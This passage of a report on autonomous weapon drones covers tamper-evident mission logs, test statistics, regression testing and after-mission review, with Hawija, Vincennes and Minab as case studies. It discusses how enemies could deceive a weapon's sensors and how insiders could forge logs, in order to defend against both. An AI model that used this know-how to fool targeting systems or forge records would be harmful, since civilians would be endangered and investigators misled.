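Maps, recognition models and the behaviour policy are harder to protect because the weapon must read them in flight, so it has to carry the key. Designers should keep that key only in memory that is erased when the power fails. Encryption also makes it harder for the people under attack to investigate the weapon. If the Russians had encrypted the data on their drones, the Ukrainian investigators might have found the cameras and computers but not the list of target types.

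A detailed log could teach an enemy how to deceive the weapon. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* warns that access to audit trails may let an adversary work out how an algorithm behaves and attack it. In the invented incident, a reader of the log would see a camera score of 0.81, a radar score of 0.42 and an attack, which suggests that fooling one sensor is enough. The enemy could paint a cheap decoy to attract the drone's weapons, or make a civilian truck look like an armoured vehicle to provoke an unlawful attack.

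Leaving the 0.75 threshold out of the log helps only a little, because an enemy who read enough entries would notice that the drone spares vehicles with a score of 0.74 and attacks those with 0.76. The unit should therefore erase the records of earlier missions from the weapon before each launch, after checking the copies on the ground.

### Making changes detectable

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a log, but an insider with the key could still rewrite it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs among the requirements for accountability. These logs allow a reviewer to detect changes but do not prevent them.

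The basic tool is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and almost any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects every hash after it.

A toy version that can be worked by hand multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Each entry is a four-digit number that starts with the minute: 1201 is the fogging warning at minute 12, 1802 is the lost link at minute 18, and 2181 is the camera score of 0.81 at minute 21. An insider then hides the warning by changing 1201 to 1200.

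| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 12 | 7 × 0 + 1201 = 1201, so **201** | 7 × 0 + 1200 = 1200, so **200** |
| Minute 18 | 7 × 201 + 1802 = 3209, so **209** | 7 × 200 + 1802 = 3202, so **202** |
| Minute 21 | 7 × 209 + 2181 = 3644, so **644** | 7 × 202 + 2181 = 3595, so **595** |

If the insider changes only the entry, a reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 200 instead of the 201 recorded in the file. A more careful insider also replaces all three hashes, so the reviewer's results match the file.

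A digital signature makes this harder. The recorder signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An insider without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for 595. But someone maintaining the recorder might extract the key, so another party, such as an inspector outside the unit, should also hold a copy of the latest hash. If the inspector's copy is 644, the false log's 595 will not match it, even if the signature is valid.

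The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, and a forger could get back to 644 by also changing the last entry to 2230. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, which makes finding such a change impractical. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the drone's 18,000 entries adds 576 kB, less than 2% of the event log.

Sending one of these hashes over the 100 kbit/s link takes about 3 milliseconds, so the drone could send its latest hash every second even though it cannot send the full log. In the incident, the last hash would have arrived at minute 18. It would have protected the fogging warning but not the scores from minute 21, which matter most. When the drone lands, the first person to connect to the recorder should send the final hash to the inspector before anyone works on the file.

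A log can have a valid chain and still be wrong or incomplete. If fog raised the camera's score to 0.81, the chain preserves the wrong score. If the camera software never passed the fogging warning to the recorder, the log passes every check without it. An insider can also cut off the end of the log, because a log that stops at minute 18 with the hash 209 is still a valid chain. A signed closing entry, or a later hash held by the inspector, would reveal the cut.

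### Custody, access and retention

Hashes also cannot find a missing file. For that, an army needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held a record and what they did with it. A Dutch case involving crewed aircraft shows what happens without one. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and at least 70 civilians died. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), the official inquiry, repeatedly asked for video that a pilot had filmed the next morning. In November 2022 the defence ministry replied that the air force had considered the video not worth keeping and overwritten it.

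Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), a letter to parliament, states that staff found the video in March 2025 in an archive at Leeuwarden air base, two months after the inquiry had published its report. The inquiry later learned that a searchable copy had reached the ministry's central archive in November 2024, before it had finished its work.

The inquiry had meanwhile received an edited video of the attack, 2 minutes and 17 seconds long, and concluded that staff had made it for publicity. The edit mixed footage from both aircraft with 26 seconds from the following morning, and left out the pilots' voices. On the full recordings, the pilots sound astonished at the size of the explosion. Somebody had apparently made one copy of the edit for a team investigating the attack on behalf of prosecutors. A hash of the original footage, taken when the aircraft landed,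 would have shown at once that the edited video was not the original.

After an autonomous weapon lands, the unit should copy everything on its recorder, check the copy's hash and lock the original away. Reviewers should work only on copies. The record of every handover needs a name, a time and the hash, and every edited version needs a reference to the original.

Access should depend on a person's task. A technician who investigates a fogged lens needs the images and warnings but not the names of the officers who approved the launch. *Key Considerations* also suggests cryptographic controls on access, so that users cannot later deny what they did. Deleting a record should require more than one person.

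Outsiders may receive only part of a record. The Dutch Ministry of Defence agreed to show one video of the Hawija attack after removing operational data, but withheld another because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate. Removing data changes a file's hash, so the public normally cannot check what remains against the original hash. A recorder can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and building the chain from those hashes. If the military then withholds an entry but publishes its hash, reviewers can still check the rest. Each entry also needs to include a long random number, because otherwise a reader could find a withheld score by hashing all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and comparing the results with the published hash.

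Armies must keep records long enough to answer questions that arise years later. The Dutch role in Hawija became public only in 2019, and the inquiry first asked for the footage in January 2021. A five-year limit would have allowed the ministry to delete everything seven months earlier. Each mission's records take up less than 5 GB, so the records of 1,000 attacks fit on a few ordinary disks, and armies can afford to keep them for decades. They must also keep the decryption keys and the software that reads the files, and copy the data to new disks before the old ones fail. Dutch government auditors, quoted by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, found original mission disks in safes with no backup. They also found that nobody had central responsibility for checking that the data remained unchanged.

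## Testing the weapon: what testers must be able to verify

Testers usually read a weapon's audit record before anyone else, while designers can still change what it contains. Testers need to establish that the weapon did the right thing for the right reason and will probably do so again. Others rely on the test results, including the lawyers who carry out the weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon.

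### From a requirement to a test

A buyer might ask for a drone that "must avoid attacking civilian vehicles". Testers cannot check this, because it sets no acceptable error rate and no conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists untestable and poorly defined requirements among the main difficulties of testing such systems. Testers can correct the wording most easily before the buyer signs a contract. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that American test policy require testers to be involved in acquisition strategies.

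A testable version might limit the behaviour policy to permitting an attack in fewer than 1% of encounters with civilian trucks in daylight with a clean lens, and require testers to show this with 95% confidence. It needs a second requirement for recognising armoured vehicles, because a drone that never attacks would pass the first.

Percentages can still mislead. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, ask exactly what a 96% recognition rate means. Suppose a drone recognises 96% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 4% of civilian trucks for them. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 trucks, it would label about 10 armoured vehicles and 8 trucks as targets, so nearly half of its targets would be civilian. A requirement should state both error rates and the expected mix of vehicles.

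Conn and colleagues also recommend assessing each autonomous capability separately, then checking how the capabilities interact. For the drone in the incident, testers would examine recognition, the response to warnings and the no-strike list before the whole aircraft. The table uses invented results to show what part of the testers' report might have looked like.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
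|---|---|---|---|
| With a clean lens, permit an attack on fewer than 1% of civilian trucks | 300 encounters with different trucks | No attacks, so the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence | Pass |
| With a fogged lens, meet the same limit | 15 encounters | No attacks, but the rate could be as high as 18% | Unproven |
| After a fogging warning, rely less on the camera | 20 encounters with the warning switched on | No attacks, but the warning never changed the combined score | Fail |
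| With a clean lens, recognise at least 90% of armoured vehicles | 200 encounters | 190 correct, so the rate is at least 91% with 95% confidence | Pass |
| Refuse to launch with a no-strike list more than 12 hours old | Launch attempts with lists just under and just over the limit | The drone accepted the first and refused the second | Pass |

Two launch attempts may be enough to test the last requirement because people wrote that rule and testers can also read the code. Software engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, warns that machine learning often breaks this connection in both directions. For example, the camera's neural network has no line of code that defines a truck in the way that one line can set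 the 12-hour limit.

When a system learns a behaviour, JSP 936 requires projects to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. Testers should therefore link the first row of the table to the training images, the model version and the records of all 300 encounters.

### Recording each trial

The third row would have been a pass if the testers had counted only attacks. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to collect data on how a system perceives its environment and processes its logic, as well as how it performs its tasks. This data includes the drone's intermediate scores, warnings and rejected alternatives. The guidebook for autonomous systems recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records a machine's internal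 decision steps.

Suppose a test drone with a fogged lens encounters a truck and does not attack. The camera's score is 0.70 and the radar's is 0.42, so the higher score is below the attack threshold of 0.75. When testers clean the lens and repeat the encounter, the camera's score for the same truck is 0.30. The fog therefore raised the camera's score by 0.40, to only 0.05 below the threshold. The result was correct, but the drone might well attack another truck or fail in thicker fog.

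A drone can also give correct results for a reason that holds only on the test range. For example, if the armoured vehicles there are the only ones on dirt tracks, a network that associates armour with dirt tracks will classify every vehicle correctly. Testers can detect this by moving an unarmoured truck onto a track and checking whether its armour score rises, even if the score stays below the threshold.

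To judge any of these results, testers need ground truth, a record of what was really there. It must come from a source other than the weapon. Range staff can list the vehicles and fit them with satellite trackers, and a second camera can photograph the drone's lens to show how much it has fogged. If people have to label vehicles from images, they shouldn't see the drone's scores first, because the scores might influence them.

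Testers should use the recorder that the weapon will carry in service, so that the tests cover it too. If they fog the lens and the log shows no warning, or if the log records a turn three seconds later than the range radar does, engineers need to fix the fault before an investigator has to rely on the log.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone wrongly permits an attack in 1% of its encounters with civilian trucks. Its chance of getting through n independent encounters without this error is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. For 100 encounters this is 37%, so 100 trials without an error are only weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For 300 it is 4.9%. After 300 trials without an error, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because a drone with a rate of 1% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

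After n trials without a failure, the upper bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total, rather than about 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high for the mission, since a drone with that rate that meets 200 civilian trucks would attack two of them on average.

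Testers should fix the number of trials in advance and keep the record of every one. Otherwise a supplier could restart the count after each failure until it got a clean run. A drone with a 1% failure rate would need about 1,940 trials on average to produce 300 clean ones in a row. Restarting is legitimate if engineers have corrected the fault, but the new count applies to a new version, and the report should still include the old failures.

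### Why a clean run can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 300 images of one truck in ten seconds, but these are closer to one trial than to 300. Repeated flights past the same vehicle are not fully independent either. Suppose testers fly past 30 trucks ten times each, and the results for any one truck have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. Each trial's record should therefore identify the vehicle, place and weather, so that reviewers can see which trials are related.

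The trials must also resemble real missions. If the drone attacked one in ten civilian trucks when its lens was fogged, it would still have about a one in five chance of passing all 15 fogged trials in the earlier table. In a damp valley where the lens is fogged in 40% of encounters, it would attack 4% of the civilian trucks it met.

The manufacturer might respond by excluding fog from the conditions in which the drone may operate, which JSP 936 calls the operational design domain. But the UK Ministry of Defence also requires projects to demonstrate safe behaviour outside that domain, so testers would then have to show that the drone stops attacking when its lens fogs.

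Testers cannot run 300 trials in every situation. Five levels of visibility, four lens conditions, six kinds of terrain, five vehicle types and four distances give 2,400 combinations, which would need 720,000 trials. The Pentagon's manual mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. With this method, testers could cover every pair of these conditions in a few dozen well-chosen trials. It works well for finding failures that two conditions cause together, but it cannot show that failures are rare.

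A failure rate measured in tests can also understate the risk in combat, because an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that cause the failure. A failure that appears in one trial in a thousand might require an unusual paint pattern and a low sun, and an enemy who discovers this can paint every decoy that way and wait for evening. *DoD Manual 5000.101* therefore requires survivability tests to include attempts to deceive the AI and to corrupt its data. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns more generally that a safety argument based on testing alone may not hold when real operating conditions differ from those in field tests.

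Developers can unintentionally weaken a test if they already know its contents. The US Department of Defense therefore requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and stays hidden from them. JSP 936 has a similar category, "verification data". Both use "test data" to mean data that the developers have used or seen, so a supplier's good result on "test data" is not independent evidence. Hidden data also gradually loses its value because developers learn something about it from each detailed failure report, so testers need to keep adding new scenes.

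Simulation lets testers run large numbers of trials affordably and try dangerous situations safely. But 100,000 simulated trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.003%. If the simulated fog is unrealistic, the result is weak evidence of how the real lens will perform. JSP 936 advises checking synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because an AI may respond to features that people do not notice. Testers can do this by repeating some live trials in the simulator and comparing the intermediate scores. If a truck gets 0.70 on the range and 0.35 in the simulator, the simulator is unreliable for that condition, even if the drone does not attack the truck in either trial.

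Technical measures of a module or system may also not correlate directly with how well it performs on a mission, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. For example, a drone might recognise nearly all armoured vehicles but take so long that they reach cover.

A test report should therefore list every unexpected result and the conditions that testers did not try or tried too few times. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, says that testers who find no negative evidence probably have not looked hard enough. Commanders can use the list directly. If the unit had known that the drone had only 15 trials with a fogged lens, it would have had a reason to recall the drone when the warning appeared, at least while the link still worked.

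### What an update does to old evidence

The 300 clean trials apply to one configuration of the drone. If engineers add images from fogged lenses to the training data and retrain the camera network, any of its scores may change, including those for trucks seen through a clean lens, so the earlier trials don't count for the new version. Evidence about the age limit on the no-strike list probably still counts if nobody has changed the code that enforces it or anything that code depends on. Testers can tell which results still count only if every result refers to a record of the exact configuration tested.

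The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an AI update. Repeating old tests to check that old abilities survive is called regression testing. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability when it learns something new. Even retraining on the same data may produce a different model, according to the Pentagon's manual.

Replay makes regression testing much faster. Engineers can run the stored images from all 300 encounters through the new version in an afternoon and look for changed scores. Suppose the drone now handles three trucks seen through a fogged lens better, but gives one truck seen through a clean lens a score of 0.77, above the threshold. The average has improved, but the drone has a new failure. Testers should also investigate large changes in scores that remain below the threshold.

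Replay cannot fully substitute for new flights. Any replay has limits, and the developers may have trained the new version on the same encounters that testers replay. A sensible approach is to replay everything, then fly new trials in the conditions where scores changed and in a random sample of the other conditions.

Changes to hardware can have the same effect as changes to software. Engineers often compress a model to fit a smaller processor, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* tells testers to consider how compression affects the model's performance.

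Test results also go out of date when nobody changes the weapon, because its surroundings change. The enemy may adopt new vehicles, or civilians may start covering their trucks with nets. Suppose 2% of civilian trucks scored above 0.60 in tests, but 9% do so on missions. Even if the drone has not yet attacked any of them, the tests no longer represent the vehicles it encounters. This is another reason to record the vehicles that the drone did not attack, with reliable information about what they were. The US Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for retesting a system after it enters service. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

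### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems stop learning before they enter service, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself from new data. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification provides less certainty about such a weapon because it describes the system at only one point in time. The article also says that the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 are not examples of weapons adapting to battlefield data.

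If an army sends out 100 identical drones and each learns from its own missions, it soon has 100 different models. With every mission, the 300 trials of the original become weaker evidence of how each drone will behave, and a flaw in one drone may not exist in the others. An enemy might also lead the drones to treat all civilian-looking trucks as targets by repeatedly driving such trucks through an area with weapons on board.

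The simplest solution is to separate collecting data from learning. The drones bring back their records, engineers train a new model centrally, and testers check it before any drone receives it. This turns continual learning into a series of ordinary updates but delays adaptation by days or weeks.

If the army cannot accept that delay, it can limit what the weapon may learn. For example, the drone might adjust how much a fogging warning lowers the camera's score, but only between 10% and 30%, while the attack threshold stays fixed. Testers could then check both ends of that range and several values in between. This works much better for one adjustable number than for a network with millions of them, where nobody can test every combination.

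The drone could carry a set of stored images, test the network on them after each change, and return to the last approved model if any result got worse. This would catch some forgetting but not mistakes on scenes outside the set. In every case, the record must include a copy of the model after each change and the data that caused the change, since otherwise nobody can replay a later decision. JSP 936 allows learning in service but requires processes that keep the behaviour acceptable.

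### Official guidance in late 2026

The United States and Britain both have test guidance that covers autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets general US policy on these weapons, and the documents below deal with testing in more detail.

| Document | Status | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| *DoD Manual 5000.101* | US rules for operational tests, effective since 9 December 2024 | Excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI |
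| US guidebook for autonomous systems | Advice on developmental tests, September 2025 | Imposes no duties |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | British directive, November 2024, compulsory where it uses "must" | Its cover note calls it an "aiming point", with many supporting tools unfinished |
| Conn and colleagues | Proposal by three experts, May 2025 | Binds no state |

The American manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, or generative AI, which includes the language models that may one day plan missions. It is meant to cover them when test methods mature, so testers of such weapons must currently look elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers further advice on AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026)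 found that the core test guidance for the Pentagon's software-buying route lacks some of the AI-specific content that testers need, so they have to combine it with supplementary guidance.

JSP 936 is to be reviewed at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a British minister called JSP 936 the principal framework for the ministry's use of AI and confirmed that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for applying it. The handbook includes templates for documenting models and whole systems, according to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*.

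### Whether test offices have the staff

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees the operational tests run by the US military services, has lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He justified the cut in a memo, writing that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

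GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That is about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. The ratio would be much higher if the office had not removed so many programmes from its list, and it does not measure lost expertise. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

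Fast-track programmes are a particular concern because they skip some of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some test requirements. The cuts also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because work stopped on a support contract. In August, a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) accused the Pentagon of providing no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

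Britain is trying to build expertise it does not yet have. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the first year of JSP 936, describes responsible AI in the ministry as at a "formative stage" and identifies the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence. An army that lacks testers may have to rely on the manufacturer's results. Its contract should at least give it the raw trial records, so independent testers can check those results later.

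## Reviewing a mission: what commanders need afterwards

Once a weapon has passed its tests, the unit that uses it finds out how it behaves against real targets. In an after-mission review, the unit examines what happened and decides what to change. It often has to finish the review before the next launch, perhaps the same day, and with fewer specialists than a test range has.

The table sets out the review in five steps and applies them to the drone that destroyed the truck.

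| Step | Records it uses | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the commander ordered | The written order, the approvals, and the area, duration, target type, target values and no-strike list as staff entered them | Attack armoured vehicles in a set area for 30 minutes |
| 2. Establish what the weapon did | Event log, images, link status and pictures of the aftermath | It lost its link at minute 18 and destroyed a civilian truck at minute 21 |
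| 3. Find where the two part | The order, the settings and the log, side by side | It obeyed every setting but did not do what the order intended |
| 4. Identify the decisions that affected safety | Approvals, warnings, rejected alternatives and the ground station's log | Launching with a nine-hour-old list, flying on after the fogging warning, attacking without a link, and using the higher score |
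| 5. Decide what to change before the next launch | Test report, replay results and a list of units with the same configuration | Recall any drone with a fogged lens, check for a newer list, and warn the other units |

In step 3, the reviewer needs the written order as well as the settings. The drone stayed inside its area and time limit, the camera's score was above the threshold, and the no-strike list was within the 12-hour limit that testers had checked. A reviewer who compared the log only with these settings would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Staff can also make mistakes when they turn an order into settings, for example by drawing the area too large.

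In step 4, the unit should examine what people did as closely as what the drone did. The link still worked for six minutes after the fogging warning, so somebody could have recalled the drone. If the warning never reached the operator's screen, engineers need to correct the ground station. If the operator saw it but had no instructions about fog, the commander needs to write some.

A commander can immediately change the weather limits, the mission length or the rule for recalling a drone. Changes to the 0.75 threshold or the higher-score rule should go to the behaviour-policy author, because the test results apply only to the configuration that testers examined. The commander should restrict the drone's use in the meantime.

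### The out-of-date no-strike list

To find out whether the list contributed to the attack, reviewers need to know not only its age but also what the truck was, and they need headquarters' dated history of its lists. They can then look for the first list that would have protected the truck.

| When headquarters first issued such a list | What follows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The unit loaded an old list | Compare the drone's list with the latest version before every launch |
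| Between launch and minute 18 | The unit could have sent the new list over the link | Send updates during the flight |
| Between minutes 18 and 21 | Nobody could have delivered it | Stop attacks when the link fails, or have a named person accept the risk |
| After the attack, or never | A newer list would not have saved the truck | Examine the scores and the fog, and ask why headquarters didn't know about the truck |

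The 12-hour limit is a poor safeguard in the first of these cases. It allows a nine-hour-old list that headquarters replaced eight hours ago but rules out a 13-hour-old list that is still current. It would be better to compare version numbers and use the age limit only when the unit cannot reach headquarters.

An attack with an ordinary guided missile shows how much harm outdated data can do. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents, according to Just Security. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and that the school building had once been part of the military base next to it.

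If the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, their records would show no fault. Reviewers would have to find out when somebody last checked the site and whether anyone had questioned the data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. A unit should therefore keep any warnings about its target data and no-strike lists, and record who received them.

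### When the trail leads to the commander

Commanders have a stake in these reviews because poor performance may result from information they supplied, such as the value of a target (Keeley, in Williams and Scharre).

The effect of such an input can be hard to foresee. Suppose a more elaborate behaviour policy multiplies the recognition score by the target's value and permits an attack if the result is at least 7.5. With a value of 10, the weapon needs a score of 0.75. If the commander enters 15 because armoured vehicles are threatening friendly troops, it needs only 0.5. Even the average of the truck's two scores, 0.615, would then permit an attack. The commander wanted to prioritise these targets and may not have realised that raising their value lowered the standard of identification. The planning software should display the required score before the commander approves the value, and the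 record should include both the value and the required score.

A commander who entered a bad value has a reason to blame something or someone else, especially if a court might later consider command responsibility. The ground station should therefore record every input automatically, and someone from outside the unit should join the review if an attack has harmed civilians. The same records can protect a commander, for instance by showing that the unit loaded the latest list available. A serious accident needs a separate safety inquiry, but the unit can't wait for its findings before deciding whether to fly again.

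Keeley recommends tracing faulty human inputs to their source so that the force can add interlocks, safeguards that block an action until a condition is met. For the drone, an interlock could prevent a launch until a second person has confirmed the version of the no-strike list.

### Records and memories on USS Vincennes

Reviewers should use the record rather than the crew's memory to establish what the weapon did. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, after the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. People identified the aircraft and decided to fire, but the ship's Aegis combat system recorded radar tracks, identification signals and the buttons that many of the operators pressed.

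The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared these recordings with the crew's accounts. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily throughout its seven-minute flight. It was at 2,500 feet when it was 44 nautical miles from the ship, 7,000 feet at 29 miles and 11,000 feet at 15 miles. When the first missile left the launcher, the airliner was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet, and the missile hit it at 13,500 feet. But several crew members remembered it descending, and the ship's report, sent more than nine hours later, repeated this.

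| | Ship's report | Aegis recordings around the time of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | About 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Course | 185° | About 210° |
| Identification signal | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s, and civilian code 6675 | Civilian code 6760 only |

The inquiry found a likely source for some of these errors. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the equipment that reads identification signals did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the equipment stayed pointed near the airport, where it could have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The altitude of 7,800 feet that one crew member remembered matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

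The tapes could not show why the crew believed, before they fired, that the airliner was descending. They showed what information was available on an operator's console, but not whether he looked at it or how he understood it. The analysts also could not extract data from the display system that the captain and his senior officers used. The inquiry had to rely on the crew's recollections for much of what they told one another.

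This left several explanations possible. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer who reported the descent might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing.

Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history command, gives another explanation in *The Fog of War*. He writes that the captain asked about the airliner by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to a descending American jet. The inquiry's timeline offers some support. About two minutes before the missile launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed in the ship's report. But only a recording of the captain's question could confirm that he used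 the wrong number.

Two senior officers who both had the inquiry's analysis of the tapes also disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the captain's decision.

The recordings were still enough to justify practical changes that didn't depend on knowing what the crew had been thinking. Fogarty recommended adding an option to display altitude on the ship's large screens, which could not show it, and a way to make the identification reader follow the selected aircraft.

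A unit that uses an autonomous weapon should record the operators' screens and voice channels as well as the weapon itself. Reviewers should ask operators for their accounts before showing them the log, because seeing it may change what they remember.

### Detecting deception and warning other units

A quick review matters most if the cause of a bad attack could affect other units. Keeley expects commanders to be among the first to notice that an enemy has tricked a weapon, and to want to warn others as soon as possible. The enemy's methods may be simple. Homeland Security Newswire lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes.

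Reviewers can rarely prove deception from a single mission. The drone's camera and radar scores for the truck differed by 0.39, but fog, a decoy or an unusual load could each explain that. Reviewers need to compare the mission with earlier ones. Suppose the scores normally differ by more than 0.3 in 4% of encounters, but this week they did in 12 of 40 encounters in one valley, instead of the expected one or two. If the drone issued a fogging warning in 11 of the 12, the weather is the more likely cause. If the lenses were clear and the vehicles never moved, the enemy may have put out painted decoys, which can fool a camera more easily than a radar. The unit can then send a piloted drone to look.

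False satellite signals leave traces in a drone's recorded position. A drone flying at 30 metres per second cannot move two kilometres in one second, so a jump of that size suggests interference or a fault in the receiver. Reviewers can check the position against the drone's speed, its heading and the landmarks in its images.

A unit that warns others should name the configuration, so that they know whether the warning applies to them. It should also describe the conditions, the evidence so far and a temporary precaution. In the truck case, it might advise units with the same behaviour policy to recall any drone that reports a fogged lens, and add that nobody has yet confirmed that fog caused the error. Troops may lose support if an unnecessary warning keeps drones on the ground, so the unit should update or withdraw its warning as the review continues.

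Units also need to speak up when they doubt another unit's information. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the cruiser Vincennes, judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave its crew better information.

### Whether a review can take under 30 minutes

Keeley says that investigators spend months on an airliner's black boxes, but armed forces will want an answer in "hours and days". He puts the time needed to review critical decisions at under 30 minutes, assuming that an expert wrote the behaviour policy in a graphical language like Compsim's. He supports this figure only with the company's own material and reports no trial that timed reviewers.

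In the truck case, a reviewer could read the four log entries and replay the rule that combined the scores in a few minutes, whatever language the rule's author used. Obtaining the history of the no-strike lists might take an hour or a day, depending on headquarters. Finding out who was in the truck requires a source on the ground, and testing the effect of fog requires engineers. Thirty minutes may therefore be enough to establish which inputs and rules led to an attack, but not to complete all five steps.

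The Vincennes inquiry took much longer. The tapes left the ship on 5 July, the first results arrived on 8 July, and Fogarty submitted his report on 28 July, 25 days after the attack. Modern computers would shorten the analysis of the tapes but not the interviews, which took up much of that time.

How long each review takes matters more as the number of attacks grows. The table shows the work needed to review 1,000 attacks, with one reviewer per attack.

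| Time per attack | Total staff hours | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 500 |
| 3 working days | 24,000 | 3,000 |

A large force can already attack at this pace. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in 2026, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that AI-assisted systems helped it do this. Autonomous weapons did not carry out these attacks; Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) lists B-2 bombers and stealth fighters among the weapons used. But the number gives an idea of what reviewers would face if autonomous weapons attacked as often.

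CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, or about 350 a day. If each review took 30 minutes, the work would take 6,500 hours and occupy 22 people for eight hours every day. A large headquarters could provide them. If each review took four hours, it would need about 175 people. Counting targets may also understate the work, because forces often use several weapons against one target, as at Minab, where three missiles struck the school compound.

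### Choosing which attacks to review

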